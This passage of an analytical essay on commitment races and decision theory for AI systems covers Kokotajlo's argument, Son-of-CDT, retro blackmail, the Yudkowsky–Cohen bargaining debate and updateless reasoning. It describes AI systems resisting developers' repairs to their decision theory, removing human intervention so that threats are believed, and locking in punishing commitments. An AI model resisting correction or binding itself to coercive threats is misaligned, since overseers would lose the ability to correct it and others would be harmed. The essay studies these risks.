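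Schelling had described the same trap with people who bargain by post. A written offer binds its writer from the moment she signs it, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. By then he may have signed his own offer. If so, each is bound to a price the other can't accept, and there is no sale.

Making commitments conditional may not solve this problem. Suppose each AI system builds a successor that demands 60 percent unless it verifies that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that if you can see that I will back down when our demands clash, you can safely demand 60 percent, leaving me with 40. Expecting this, I keep my demand unconditional, and so do you. Schelling made a similar point about threats, which are less believable when the other side can see a loophole.

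At most, this reasoning shows why an agent may be reluctant to include an escape clause, and the Center says only that the systems might reason this way. If both sides included the clause, neither would be ruined, but the difficulty is that each would still prefer to be the only one without it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. Someone who wants others to believe a threat therefore has a reason to hand the decision to a machine.

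When commitments clash, both sides usually want to undo them. Schelling points out that wanting to isn't enough, because each way of undoing the commitments leads to a different outcome and the parties disagree about which one to use. Human negotiators often find an excuse, such as reinterpreting "productivity" so that one side can make a concession that is consistent with its old position, at least on paper. A successor that follows exact instructions would have much less room to do this, since its commitment was believable because the instructions were exact.

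Agents that aren't greedy can also make early commitments that lead to conflict. Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that end up at war after rewriting themselves only to punish bullies. One measures bullying by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and these two standards of fair division can differ a good deal.

Suppose that systems A and B have to divide 100 units of computing power and get nothing if they fail to agree. A can use all 100, but B can use only 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, so each side gets 50 (50 × 50 is 2,500, while 60 × 40, for example, is 2,400). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is two-thirds, so A gets about 67 and B about 33.

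If A has adopted the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and B the Nash standard, A asks for 67 and B asks for 50. Each believes it is asking for its fair share and sees the other as a bully it has committed to punish. If both had thought more before the rewrite, they might have realized that reasonable agents disagree about fairness. But war breaks out only if each has chosen a severe punishment and made no allowance for honest disagreement, so the example describes a specific mistake that an agent could avoid.

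Dafoe and colleagues give some reason to think a hurried agent would be likely to make mistakes this crude. They observe that commitments that depend on what others do are usually much harder to construct than simple ones, probably because the agent has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. The careful version of "punish bullies" is full of conditions and exceptions, whereas an agent can commit to the simple version right away.

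### Kokotajlo's replies to his critics

Kokotajlo described his claims as strong but weakly held, and concluded that he wasn't certain the problem was a big one. In September 2020, about a year after publishing the post, he added that he considered it one of the most important things to think about. He also answered three objections, some more convincingly than others.

One objection is that an AI system which falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for every other argument that tells it to act before it is too late, and so would be too gullible to hurt anybody. Kokotajlo replies that this would be nice, that nobody should count on it, and that it may be worth looking for other arguments of the same form. This barely answers the objection. He could have said that the argument for committing early is sometimes right. The house buyer in Schelling's example does get his price,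 and a driver who knows that *q* is 5 percent does better by locking her steering. An AI system could therefore see through every fraudulent "last chance" offer and still accept this argument.

Another objection is that threats, surrender to threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, so there is no reason to expect them to be common among AI systems. The best two of Kokotajlo's several answers are that AI systems could make far more drastic commitments, since they can alter their own code, and that they could more easily convince others they will keep them. For instance, an AI system could adopt what game theorists call a grim trigger, which means punishing a single offence forever.

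Both answers fit well with Schelling's account. Threats and commitments are common in human life, for example in wage disputes. Fights are much rarer, and one likely reason is that people can often get out of their commitments. Negotiators reinterpret their promises, and governments find wording that lets them back down. The human record is reassuring about commitments of this kind, but it gives little information about commitments that nobody can escape.

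However, the same abilities would also help AI systems cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues point out that one player can solve a Prisoner's Dilemma by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does, while an unconditional commitment would not be enough. Better ways of making commitments would help AI systems both make threats and make trustworthy deals, and Kokotajlo's answer doesn't show which use would dominate.

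His remaining answers are weaker. He says that some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than human ones, which is plausible for software that can run in many places, but he gives no argument for it. He also expects reputation to restrain AI systems less than it restrains people, partly because an AI system may not believe that there are other powerful agents who would exploit any weakness it showed. But a system that doubts such agents exist has hardly anybody to race against. It would be more willing to give in to the one bully it does meet, but it would also lose most of its reason to commit early.

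Kokotajlo notes that people do make brutal threats and get into destructive fights, especially where there is no government, and says we should want AI systems to be less prone to this than we are. That is a good reason to work on the problem, but it isn't evidence that AI systems will behave worse than people.

The most serious objection is that capable agents wouldn't be so stupid, since even an ordinary reader can see how the war over fairness comes about and think of a better commitment. Kokotajlo accepts that an agent will weigh its reasons for hurrying against its reasons to learn more, but replies that the reasons for hurrying still push it to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. When it commits, it may not yet be as smart as we are in the ways that matter, and even if it is wiser, it may make a mistake nobody has anticipated.

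This reply shows that there is pressure to commit early, but not that the pressure is strong enough to make an agent commit before thinking carefully. A sensible agent that knows it could never undo a commitment would be more cautious about making one, and the Chicken example suggests that an agent with even a little doubt about its guess would often do better to think first. The reply also covers only agents that give in to whoever has committed before them, and some people think a well-designed agent would refuse to give in.

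The reply is most convincing for new AI systems. A new system among rivals has a reason to hurry as soon as it can bind itself, whereas people discussing the fairness war can take as long as they like because nobody is about to commit against them.

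## What does a flawed decision theory become when the agent rewrites itself?

An agent can also lock in a flaw just by improving itself according to the standards it already has, even when no rival is hurrying it and no device holds it to its choice.

CDT is the clearest example, because even its followers agree that they should sometimes arrange to stop following it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that you should commit yourself to one-boxing if you can do so before the prediction. He means a strong commitment that turns your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan. People can rarely do this, but an AI system that could edit its own code might bind itself with regard to every future predictor at once, though the rule it would write for itself is odder than "take one box".

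### A rewrite on Tuesday

Suppose that on Tuesday a CDT agent becomes able to rewrite itself. On Friday it will face Newcomb's problem twice, with two predictors who never make mistakes. The first scanned the agent on Monday, foresaw any rewriting it would do on Tuesday, and decided that evening what to put in her opaque box. The second will scan the agent on Wednesday and decide then what to put in hers.

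The agent compares some rules it could adopt. If it becomes a one-boxer, the Wednesday predictor will find a one-boxer and put the million in her box, so the agent will get $1,000,000 from her instead of $1,000. But nothing it writes on Tuesday can change what the Monday predictor has already done. As in the ordinary problem, taking both of her boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the chance *p* that the opaque one is full. Over the two games together, the sums look like this:

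| Rule adopted on Tuesday | What the agent expects on Tuesday | What it gets on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Always take both boxes | *p* × $1,000,000 + $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Always take one box | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Take one box only if the scan came after the rewrite | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

The agent adopts the rule with a date in it because it expects that rule to earn $1,000 more than always taking one box. The Monday predictor foresaw this and left her box empty. If the agent had been the kind that would choose on Tuesday to always take one box, she would have foreseen that instead, and the agent would have gone home with $2,000,000, which is $999,000 more than it gets with the dated rule.

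The agent makes this mistake even if it knows that the Monday predictor is never wrong. It may work out that *p* must be zero, since it is about to adopt the dated rule. It then reasons that her box is empty and that $1,000 is better than nothing.

This dated rule is an instance of Son-of-CDT, the decision rule that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow. In Soares and Fallenstein's general description, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time *t* will make itself act, from then on, in whatever way has the best causal effects as judged at *t*. It will do well with every predictor whose involvement begins after *t*, but still do badly with the others.

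People who resolve to reason better can also end up with an exception for predictions made before their resolution. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past*, one reader imagines two friends, both firm believers in CDT, who have just heard of Newcomb's problem and wonder why they shouldn't commit to one-boxing right away. Another reader replies that if they follow CDT in making this commitment, they will one-box only when the prediction was made after their talk. They will still take both boxes if it was made earlier, even if the predictor knew how the talk would end. This reader concludes that there is "no real way for a CDT agent to fix itself".

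### Why the successor stays as it is

Suppose that on Thursday the successor considers editing its code to drop the exception. It judges the change by what would have been best from Tuesday's standpoint. On Tuesday the Monday box was already full or empty, so dropping the exception would lose $1,000 and gain nothing. The successor therefore keeps the exception, and it will give the same answer in a century, however long and intelligently it reflects.

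A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent using it to decide whether to replace it would choose to keep it. CDT isn't reflectively stable, because a CDT agent that expects to meet predictors will replace it. The replacement, Son-of-CDT, is reflectively stable, so the agent changes only once, and its new rule permanently refers to the date of that change.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes logical decision theories (LDT), a family that includes functional decision theory. An LDT agent treats its choice and a predictor's forecast of that choice as outputs of the same procedure. It would also take one box from the Monday predictor, so its choice doesn't depend on when the prediction was made.

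It would also see no reason to change, at least in cases like these. Two agents can therefore each be content with their own rule, even after unlimited reflection, and still disagree about what to do with the Monday box. This supports the view that decision theories behave more like values than beliefs. It also means that an agent's stability is very weak evidence that its rule is good.

An agent that counts only the effects of its rewriting has no reason to remove the exception from its successor's rule just to make the rule tidier, because the exception gains it $1,000. A philosopher might still find the case for removing it persuasive. People often like two-boxing because a two-boxer always takes all the money available, but the successor has already given up that principle by leaving the Wednesday predictor's $1,000 behind.

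Some defenders of CDT argue that it could be the correct account of rational choice even though a rational agent would rewrite itself to follow something else. They distinguish a standard for judging which acts are rational from a procedure for making decisions. Utilitarians often draw the same distinction. You can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, and also that people who try to calculate happiness all day will produce less of it. Similarly, you would have a reason to become a worse person if somebody planned to destroy the world unless you did.

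This is a respectable defence of CDT, but the agent still doesn't end up with the $2,000,000. A defender will say that the second million was never available to a rational agent.

### What counts as "before"

Arbital illustrates the difference between causal decision theory (CDT) and logical decision theory (LDT) with an election in which Kang has 50,220 votes and Kodos has 50,833. A CDT agent reasons that one more vote for Kang would bring his total to 50,221 and Kodos would still win. An LDT agent considers that other people may be deciding by the same reasoning, so its decision could settle many votes at once.

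On one account, a voter who followed CDT until she was 20 and then adopted Son-of-CDT would act together with her friends if they came to think alike during the summer after her twentieth birthday, when they spent weeks talking about voting. She would disregard any similarity that came from growing up together, having the same teachers or belonging to the same species, although these may be much better reasons to expect them to reason alike.

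Critics of this example doubt that she would count even the summer, and they seem to be right in part. Rewriting herself at 20 helps her only if it leads her friends to vote differently. It does if her new way of thinking shaped what was said that summer. If she and her friends merely read the same book when they were 25, the likeness is recent, but her rewrite didn't produce it. The test is whether the other person's behaviour traces back to the agent as it is after the rewrite, so Son-of-CDT is less cooperative than the simple version with the date suggests. Two AI systems that learned from the same text might reason in nearly the same way and still defect against each other in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither caused the other to reason that way.

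The same goes for predictors. If someone makes a prediction on Thursday using a backup of the agent from Monday, the agent will treat her as if she had predicted on Monday, because her prediction is based on Monday's version of the agent.

### Retro blackmail

In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case, a rogue researcher has stolen an AI system's source code. His virus would cost him and the system $150 million each, and the system can stop it by paying him $100 million. He deploys it only if he is confident the system will pay. The system's one chance to make itself refuse comes after the theft, and he knows about it, so he has to work out from the original code whether the system will take that chance.

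To predict this, he in effect runs a simulated copy of the original system and watches whether it rewrites itself. The real system's losses are:

| | The simulated system rewrites itself | The simulated system doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **The real system rewrites itself** | $0 (no virus) | $150 million (virus, refuses to pay) |
| **The real system doesn't** | $0 (no virus) | $100 million (virus, pays) |

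A CDT agent sees that nothing it does now can affect the simulated system. If the simulated system rewrites itself, the real one is safe whatever it does. If the simulated system doesn't, the real one saves $50 million by not rewriting itself. So the agent leaves its code alone. The simulated system starts from the same code and faces the same choice, so it does the same, and the agent loses $100 million. It would have lost nothing if both had rewritten themselves.

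Blackmail of the usual kind has a simple cure. When a CDT agent knows that somebody is about to steal its current code, it would pay for the chance to make itself refuse all demands first, because the thief would then be reading the new version. The cure fails here because the researcher reads the original, and giving the agent its chance before the theft makes no difference as long as the original is what he gets. (Even a CDT agent would see the point of guarding or deleting old copies of itself, since that physically prevents the theft.)

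The agent may even resist the change. If it is sure that the simulated system won't rewrite itself, it expects the rewrite to raise its own loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay up to $49 million to stop anyone from installing the change. This is a problem for developers who plan to repair a flawed decision theory from outside, because a CDT agent could regard the repair as harmful.

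The example doesn't depend on perfect prediction. A researcher who gains $100 million if the system pays and loses $150 million if it doesn't will come out ahead on average whenever the chance of payment is above 60 percent, although a cautious one would want better odds. He also doesn't need the nerve to carry out a threat, since the virus goes off by itself. He does need an old copy of the system that he can still use to predict how the present one decides. This is easier to get for software than for a human victim, because developers keep earlier versions.

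### The $9.99 argument

Bargaining is more common than blackmail with stolen code. In an online discussion in 2018, Yudkowsky argued that an LDT agent could exploit CDT agents, and everything they build, in almost any negotiation. Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, disputed this.

Cohen began by saying he was more than 99 percent sure that a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals would bring about a good future. He accepted that it would soon replace itself with another agent, and he was happy to trust whichever agent it judged should take over. He thought researchers should spend their time on different problems.

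Yudkowsky agreed up to a point. He thought that the first very powerful AI system should do a limited job, such as preventing a dangerous system built three months later from destroying the world. CDT might be good enough for this if the system reasoned only about things close to it in space, time and probability, wasn't superintelligent in every field, and couldn't freely rewrite itself. He still wanted its builders to understand the better theory, so that they would know which limits to impose. Similarly, he argued, we would have more trust in a programmer's choice of a simple sorting method if she also understood the complicated one she had rejected.

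Without those limits, Yudkowsky expected an LDT agent to take nearly all the gains from any deal. Suppose the two agents play the ultimatum game with $10, offers can be in cents, and the CDT agent makes the offer. The LDT agent refuses anything under $9.99. The CDT agent can predict this, and keeping a cent is better than getting nothing, so it offers $9.99.

The CDT agent might try to protect itself by building a successor that never offers more than $5. But it predicts that the LDT agent will still refuse anything under $9.99, so this successor would earn nothing, while a compliant one would earn a cent. It therefore builds the compliant one. The LDT agent refuses lower offers because it has worked out that the CDT agent will reason this way. The CDT agent treats this refusal as a fixed fact about the world, because no physical act of its own causes it.

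Cohen asked whether the first AI system, before it had rivals, could go through this reasoning and make itself unexploitable in time. Yudkowsky said no, because whenever the system considered the question, it would make the same calculation and conclude that being tough gains it nothing against an opponent who will ignore its toughness.

Cohen then objected that nobody could say which agents count as the successors of a CDT agent, because agents cause other agents to exist in many ways. If every agent that comes after a CDT agent counts, then everybody counts, because some humans have already followed CDT. In a later essay he tried narrower definitions. If successors are later agents with similar goals, then no AI system with humanlike goals could ever get a fair deal. If they are agents that somebody made on purpose, in a chain leading back to a follower of CDT, then an AI system would count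 because one of its engineers had once been a convinced two-boxer, or had a parent who was. An LDT agent that held out against all of these would hold out against nearly everyone, and Cohen doubted that a competent agent would do that.

Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to arrive at, and that it is as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen disagreed, and thought Son-of-CDT could be almost anything, depending on which adversaries the agent expected to meet. If the LDT agent would treat some kind of successor fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind.

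Cohen's argument defeats the idea of sorting agents by ancestry, but the LDT agent can instead ask whether the firmness it sees would still be there if firmness weren't profitable. Suppose some builders made a bargaining system that never offers more than $5 only because they believed in equal shares. It will stick to $5 whatever the other side does, so holding out against it earns nothing. But if a CDT agent built the same system because it expected others to yield, it would have built something softer had it expected refusal, so holding out against that system is profitable. The two systems could have identical code, and only the second would be exploitable. A CDT agent therefore can't solve the problem by building whichever kind of successor gets fair treatment, because building it for that reason makes the successor exploitable.

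However, the LDT agent can draw this distinction only if it knows a lot about why somebody built the system it faces. Another participant in the discussion asked how the agent would find out. A successor could hide its history, or at least leave the LDT agent unsure of it.

This uncertainty costs the LDT agent money. Suppose it meets a proposer who offers $5 and seems unwilling to go higher. Let *f* be the chance that the proposer is a disguised successor, whose builder would have had it offer $9.99 if the LDT agent's policy were to refuse. Otherwise the proposer truly won't go above $5. If the LDT agent must either always refuse or always accept, it gets *f* × $9.99 on average from refusing and $5 from accepting. Refusing is better only if *f* is above about one half. A successor can therefore get a fair deal as long as at least about half of the proposers that look like it truly won't go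 above $5.

This is the strongest objection to Yudkowsky's claim, though hiding the exception may be difficult. An agent that wants others to believe in its commitments usually has to let them inspect it, and a rule with an exception for everything before a certain date is a strong hint about where it came from. The successor could delete the exception, but it would then give up the $1,000 that the exception was meant to secure.

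The $9.99 figure also assumes that the CDT agent predicts the LDT agent correctly. If it wrongly expects the LDT agent to accept $5, it offers $5, the LDT agent refuses, and both get nothing. A stubborn agent has reason to ask for less if it isn't sure its opponent understands it. So $9.99 is better read as the most an LDT agent could extract in ideal conditions than as a forecast.

Cohen also pointed out that the problem is unfair by the standards of people who favour functional decision theory. They count a test as fair only if the result depends on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand, but this opponent treats agents according to their origins. Cohen rightly gave this objection little weight, since an agent can still lose money to an unfair opponent.

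Cohen's remaining objection was that an unlimited first AI system would prevent any rival from appearing, and that he would count a limited one as a success only if it could do the same. He admitted that relying on this objection would concede a lot, because it would mean accepting that a CDT agent might be exploitable. The objection also does not help if several developers have systems of similar ability, or if the system eventually meets something it could never have prevented, such as an AI system built by another civilisation.

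### How much stays uncorrected

In the Tuesday example, rewriting raised the agent's winnings from $2,000 to $1,001,000, so self-correction does work in a large class of cases. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself will learn to deal well with anyone who examines its current self, copies it makes from now on, and rivals who respond to what they see it do. The flaw remains when it deals with people who know only its earlier self, agents that it did not cause to resemble it, and opponents who can see why it is being tough.

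For a human, the uncorrected part might hardly matter. It matters more for AI systems because a developer can train one model and run thousands of copies of it. A copy that rewrote itself by CDT's standards would cooperate with its own future copies but remain willing to defect against all the others, which had separated from it before the rewrite. This problem would not arise if the developers corrected the model before copying it. The stored original would also be less dangerous, since it would be the corrected version.

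Timing therefore matters even without a race. The rewrite doesn't help with any scan, copy or leak made before it, so a CDT agent that understood its situation would want to rewrite itself as soon as it could. Hurrying does the agent little harm if its only flaw is CDT's treatment of predictors. But an agent that hurries to lock in the rule it will use to judge all its later options may also lock in mistakes it hasn't noticed yet.

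All of this describes an agent that judges every change strictly by CDT, and such an agent has no way to fix itself. An AI system with inclinations as mixed as Kimi's might leave the exception out, for a reason that a strict CDT agent would give no weight. But if the system had already rewritten itself strictly by CDT, it would have lost those inclinations.

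## Does updateless reasoning avoid the problem or bring it on sooner?

If an agent that rewrites itself by CDT's standards keeps part of its old flaw, perhaps capable agents will adopt updateless reasoning instead, and follow the plan that looked best before they learned their present situation. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, reports hearing a motto in discussions of conflict between powerful AI systems that one danger or another won't arise because superintelligences will just be updateless. The idea is appealing because, for example, a blackmailer gains nothing by committing early if his victim was always going to refuse.

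But becoming updateless is itself a commitment, and a much larger one than throwing away a steering wheel.

### Committing to everything at once

Soto describes updatelessness as just a commitment to maximise expected value from the perspective of your prior, the probabilities you start from before seeing any evidence. The house buyer's bet in Schelling's example covered one price for one house, but an updateless agent settles on a policy for everything it might observe. If it may learn the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, its policy covers all 1,024 possible combinations of answers. With twenty questions, it covers more than a million.

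An updateless agent doesn't have to write out in advance what it will do in every situation. It can wait until it is in a situation and then work out which action is best there according to its starting beliefs. But those beliefs already determine the answer, so one bad estimate among them can spoil thousands of decisions the agent hasn't faced yet.

An updateless agent still uses what it observes, because that is the best policy in most ordinary situations. Its starting beliefs determine which observations it should act on, and how. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents this family of theories as a way of cooperating with your past self, and a past self can ask for flexible as well as rigid behaviour.

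Much depends, then, on when the agent fixes its starting beliefs. Macé, Clifton and Kollin point out in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) that in a commitment race, agents known to be updateless have an advantage over agents that aren't. A race may therefore push early AI systems to become updateless as soon as they can, with whatever beliefs they have at the time. Suppose one of the drivers who can lock their steering becomes updateless while she is certain that only 5 percent of other drivers will pull the lever. She will keep pulling hers even after half the drivers she meets have crashed into her, because her starting beliefs give her no reason to count the crashes as evidence.

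### Choosing in advance what to act on

Soto's case against the motto starts from a variation on the coin toss in which the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, with odd counting as tails and even as heads. Before the predictor turns up, you don't know the digit, so you want to be someone who pays. Once you work out that it is odd, you no longer care about the even case and you keep your $100. You therefore have a reason not to learn the digit, or at least not to act on it. But you also have the usual reasons to learn mathematics, since you can't tell in advance what it will be useful for.

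Soto thinks this trade-off applies to every piece of information. An agent that acts on what it learns can respond better to the world, but other agents can then steer it. In Chicken, for example, a driver who dares only if the other driver doesn't will never crash, but anyone who learns of this policy can win by daring.

Soto considers an agent that learns everything first and then ignores whatever it would have been better off not knowing. If its method of choosing what to ignore depends on the information, Soto argues, rivals can still influence the agent through it. Otherwise, the agent is simply being updateless. There are many positions between ignoring nothing and ignoring everything. With three pieces of information, an agent could commit to ignoring any combination of them, which gives eight possible commitments, and each further piece doubles the number. But the agent has to choose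 a commitment before it has the information, and a bad choice stays in force.

Yudkowsky objected, in the comments on Soto's essay, that he didn't recognise updateless reasoning in a picture of agents who are afraid to learn things. On his account, learning means reacting to new information as your past self would have wanted, so information can't hurt you unless someone is willing to lose something just to punish you for having it. Another reader applied this to commitment races, where agents race because they expect that learning about their rivals will weaken them, and blamed the races on faulty reasoning that treats accurate information as a hazard. An updateless agent can always do what its ignorant self would have done, so it should have no need to hurry.

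Both sides are partly right, as an example shows. Two updateless agents are about to play Chicken, with payoffs of 1 for winning, −1 for swerving alone and −10 for a crash. Each can read the other's policy with no deduction from its payoff. Each starts out 95 percent sure that the other will adapt to whatever policy it finds, and sees a 5 percent chance that the other will drive straight no matter what.

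- A policy of daring whatever you learn has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10), or 0.45.
- A policy of swerving when you learn that the other is going to dare has an expected payoff of −1, because an adaptable opponent will read it and dare.

Both agents choose to dare no matter what they learn. Each then reads the other's policy, sees that a crash is coming, and still dares. They lose 10 each.

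Neither agent was afraid of information, and neither would have done better by refusing to look, so Yudkowsky's description of updateless reasoning holds up. But the information didn't help them either, because both had already decided not to act on it. The 5 percent probability they started with led them to ruin, and if each had instead assumed that the other probably reasons the same way, neither would have chosen that policy. The two sides therefore disagree less about what updateless agents do than about how good an agent's beliefs will be when it becomes updateless.

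Soto accepts that it helps for an agent to allow for its own ignorance from the start and pick a policy that leaves room to reconsider, but answers that "eventually your prior needs to end". An agent can only allow for complications it has some idea of, and Soto expects these to run out well before it knows enough to make any permanent commitment.

An ideal agent that is already updateless doesn't need to hurry, because nothing it learns later can weaken its position. Agents that haven't yet become updateless have a reason to do so before they learn something discouraging. Real agents also need time to work out what their starting beliefs recommend, and in the process they discover mathematical facts, including facts about how a rival with known code will behave. An agent that wants to keep its bargaining position then has to decide how much of its own thinking to act on.

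One reader proposed that an agent be updateless about what it observes but act freely on anything it works out by calculation. Nobody would then have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and races to commit would end sensibly. The reader accepted that such an agent would lose in cases like the one with the digit of pi. Soto doubts that the line between observation and calculation is sharp, and that every other agent would respect it. Agents that don't could still exploit those that do. That seems a fair criticism of the proposal as a complete solution, but a rule that fails only against unusual opponents would be much better than committing after almost no thought.

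Soto also argues that superintelligences may not solve this problem just by being smarter. Getting smarter makes it easier to beat a human at Go, but not a copy of yourself. Coordinating with rivals may be more like playing a copy, because better minds find better ways both to cooperate and to cheat. Soto puts the probability that most superintelligences will settle on the same well-defined degree of updatelessness and easily avoid commitment races below 50 percent. Still, Soto gives a high probability to almost all deliberation being mostly safe in practice, because of the habits of thought and values that real agents have. The danger is greatest early on, while an agent's beliefs about other agents are still crude.

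### Possibilities nobody had thought of

The agents' mistakes so far have been bad estimates, but a starting set of beliefs can also leave out a possibility entirely. Philosophers use "awareness growth" to mean conceiving of a possibility you had never considered, as opposed to learning which known possibility is true. Macé and colleagues give the example of a player who discovers partway through a board game that it has a rule she didn't know about.

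Bayes' rule doesn't cover what to do when you think of a new possibility. If you are sure that either X or Y is true and then think of a third possibility, Z, the rule leaves the probability of Z at zero whatever the evidence. You have to start again with a new set of probabilities.

You could prepare by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". This is a good idea because it would make you more cautious about irreversible commitments. But you still wouldn't know what to do about a particular surprise, such as a rival with a notion of fairness you had never imagined.

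A popular rule for choosing the new probabilities is to keep the old ones in proportion. If you thought X three times as likely as Y, at 75 and 25 percent, and you now give Z 20 percent, X gets 60 and Y gets 20. The rule doesn't tell you how much to give Z. Critics add that the new idea can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. For example, you might think an AI system is three times as likely to use the Nash standard of fairness as the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard. If it then occurs to you that its developers may have trained it on rulings by arbitrators who favour Kalai–Smorodinsky, you should lower that ratio.

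Adding possibilities as you go can weaken a learner's guarantees, even outside bargaining. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, by Sterkenburg and de Heide, examines an earlier method of this kind, "open-minded Bayesianism", after which Macé and colleagues named their own. If an ordinary Bayesian learner gives the true hypothesis some probability at the start, its beliefs are guaranteed to end up agreeing with that hypothesis. The open-minded method loses this guarantee. The paper also offers a modified method that keeps a version of it, so the loss comes from how the original method adds hypotheses, not from adding them at all.

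### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé and colleagues call an updateless agent "closed-minded" if it sticks to its original plan when its awareness grows, as though nothing had happened. This at least makes the agent consistent over time, but it can leave the agent with no instructions, for instance if a newly discovered rule forbids the move it had planned.

An open-minded agent revises its starting beliefs. Macé and colleagues define this in two steps:

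1. The agent has *open-minded priors* if, whenever its awareness grows, it adopts the probabilities that it now thinks it should have had at time 0, over all the possibilities it can now conceive of. Time 0 is the standpoint from which it became updateless.
2. It then follows whichever policy looks best from that corrected standpoint, choosing among the policies that fit what it has already done.

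The agent still doesn't update on evidence in the ordinary way. It asks what it should have planned if it had known from the beginning that such a thing was possible.

Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. He foresees perfectly what Alice will do and chooses his best response, so he dares if she would swerve in response and swerves if she would dare anyway. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare. These payoffs differ from those in the earlier games, where winning was worth 1. Once he has dared, swerving is better for her, but if her policy is to dare regardless, he never dares. This is much the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

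Now suppose that some predictors are "crazy" and dare whatever Alice's policy is. They needn't be irrational. One may have misread her, for example, and the same label would fit an opponent that had bound itself to an idea of fairness she has never heard of. Let *p* be the probability that Alice gives, at the outset, to meeting a crazy predictor:

- If her policy is always to dare, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0, while a crazy one crashes into her and she gets −10. The expected payoff is −10*p*.
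- If her policy is to swerve when he dares, both kinds dare and she gets −1 every time.

Alice should always dare if *p* is below 10 percent, and should be ready to swerve if it is above.

The difficulty arises if Alice has never conceived of crazy predictors. She adopts the policy of always daring and expects a payoff of 0 with no risk. When the predictor dares, which she had thought impossible, it occurs to her that he may be crazy. (Macé and colleagues note that she might instead wonder whether she had misperceived, but they set that aside.) A closed-minded Alice still dares, while an open-minded Alice asks what *p* should have been.

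If she decides that the two kinds of predictor deserved equal probability, the policies compare like this:

| | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average at *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed-minded: dare** | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| **Open-minded: swerve** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Splitting the probability evenly is only an illustration. Macé and colleagues think it somewhat more realistic for Alice to consider how opponents come to be the way they are, for example how evolution might have shaped them.

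Suppose that after such an inquiry she puts *p* at 5 percent. Always daring then has an expected payoff of −0.5, which is better than −1, so the open-minded Alice also dares. She does this even though she can work out that she is about to crash, because a normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved. An agent that simply learned from what it saw would swerve here and lose only 1, but every normal predictor would know this and dare. Open-minded updatelessness changes only the beliefs behind the policy and keeps most of the rigidity of updateless reasoning, including the readiness to take actions that harm the agent.

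### The price of an open mind

With *p* at 50 percent, a normal predictor can take advantage of Alice. He knows that if he dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve. She gets −1 against him, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues call this being exploitable through awareness growth. An agent is exploitable in this way if some kind of opponent does best by making it aware of something, and its new policy then does worse against that opponent than its old one would have. They also describe an "unexploitable" version of open-mindedness, in which the agent revises its policy except when doing so would make it exploitable. In this game the exception applies, so the unexploitable Alice dares, like the closed-minded one, and averages −5 by her revised beliefs. No rule can always give the agent the best policy by its revised beliefs and also protect it from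 this kind of exploitation. Macé and colleagues choose the best policy and accept being exploited sometimes. Their choice seems right, since the alternative loses five times as much in this game.

One reader thought the proposal gave up the whole point of commitment. In the ordinary game of Chicken, a driver who might take back her commitment is in a weaker position than one who can't. If she thinks some drivers are crazy, the reader said, she should estimate how many and then commit or not, without leaving herself a way to change her mind. The proposal's defenders replied that the open-minded agent gives up nothing by its own standard, since its policy is the one it would have chosen at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now.

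This reader was describing an agent that has already thought of every kind of opponent, which has no use for open-mindedness because its awareness never grows. For any other agent, the objection is partly right. Being able to revise its policy does put the agent at a disadvantage against opponents who know how to trigger a revision. Whether it should accept that disadvantage depends on how much it has probably overlooked, and an AI system that became updateless soon after it first could has probably overlooked a lot.

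Kokotajlo raised the more serious objection that the commitment race could continue in another form. Agents could commit to crazy-looking strategies in order to bring them to the attention of open-minded rivals, who would then revise their starting beliefs and give way. One of the proposal's defenders answered that the open-minded agent is no worse off than one that had known about crazy opponents from the beginning, and that an opponent can only make it aware of things it would have wanted to know.

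How far this answers Kokotajlo depends on how the agent chooses its new probabilities. If it gives half of its probability to any strange opponent it hears about, anyone can manipulate it. If it instead estimates how common such opponents were likely to be, the threat itself doesn't raise the estimate, and the probability of an exotic threat will usually fall below the 10 percent line. But if opponents learn that open-minded agents give way above some threshold, more of them may find it worthwhile to become truly committed, which would raise an honest estimate of *p*. Kokotajlo accepted that someone's starting beliefs are probably harder to influence than their present ones, but wanted to see how much of the problem this solves.

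Kokotajlo also found the idea of rebuilding an earlier state of belief "fishy". To do it, you have to remove everything you have learned from observation and keep everything you have learned by thinking, and it isn't clear that the two can be separated. Suppose Alice first hears of a mathematical claim and sees its proof in the same minute. What probability should she have given the claim at time 0, if she had been aware of it but hadn't seen the proof? Nobody has a good general answer. The defenders replied that every theory that needs starting beliefs about mathematics has this problem. They are right, but open-minded updatelessness is still only a plan for a theory, because its most difficult component is missing. Macé and colleagues say that they take the method of setting priors as given.

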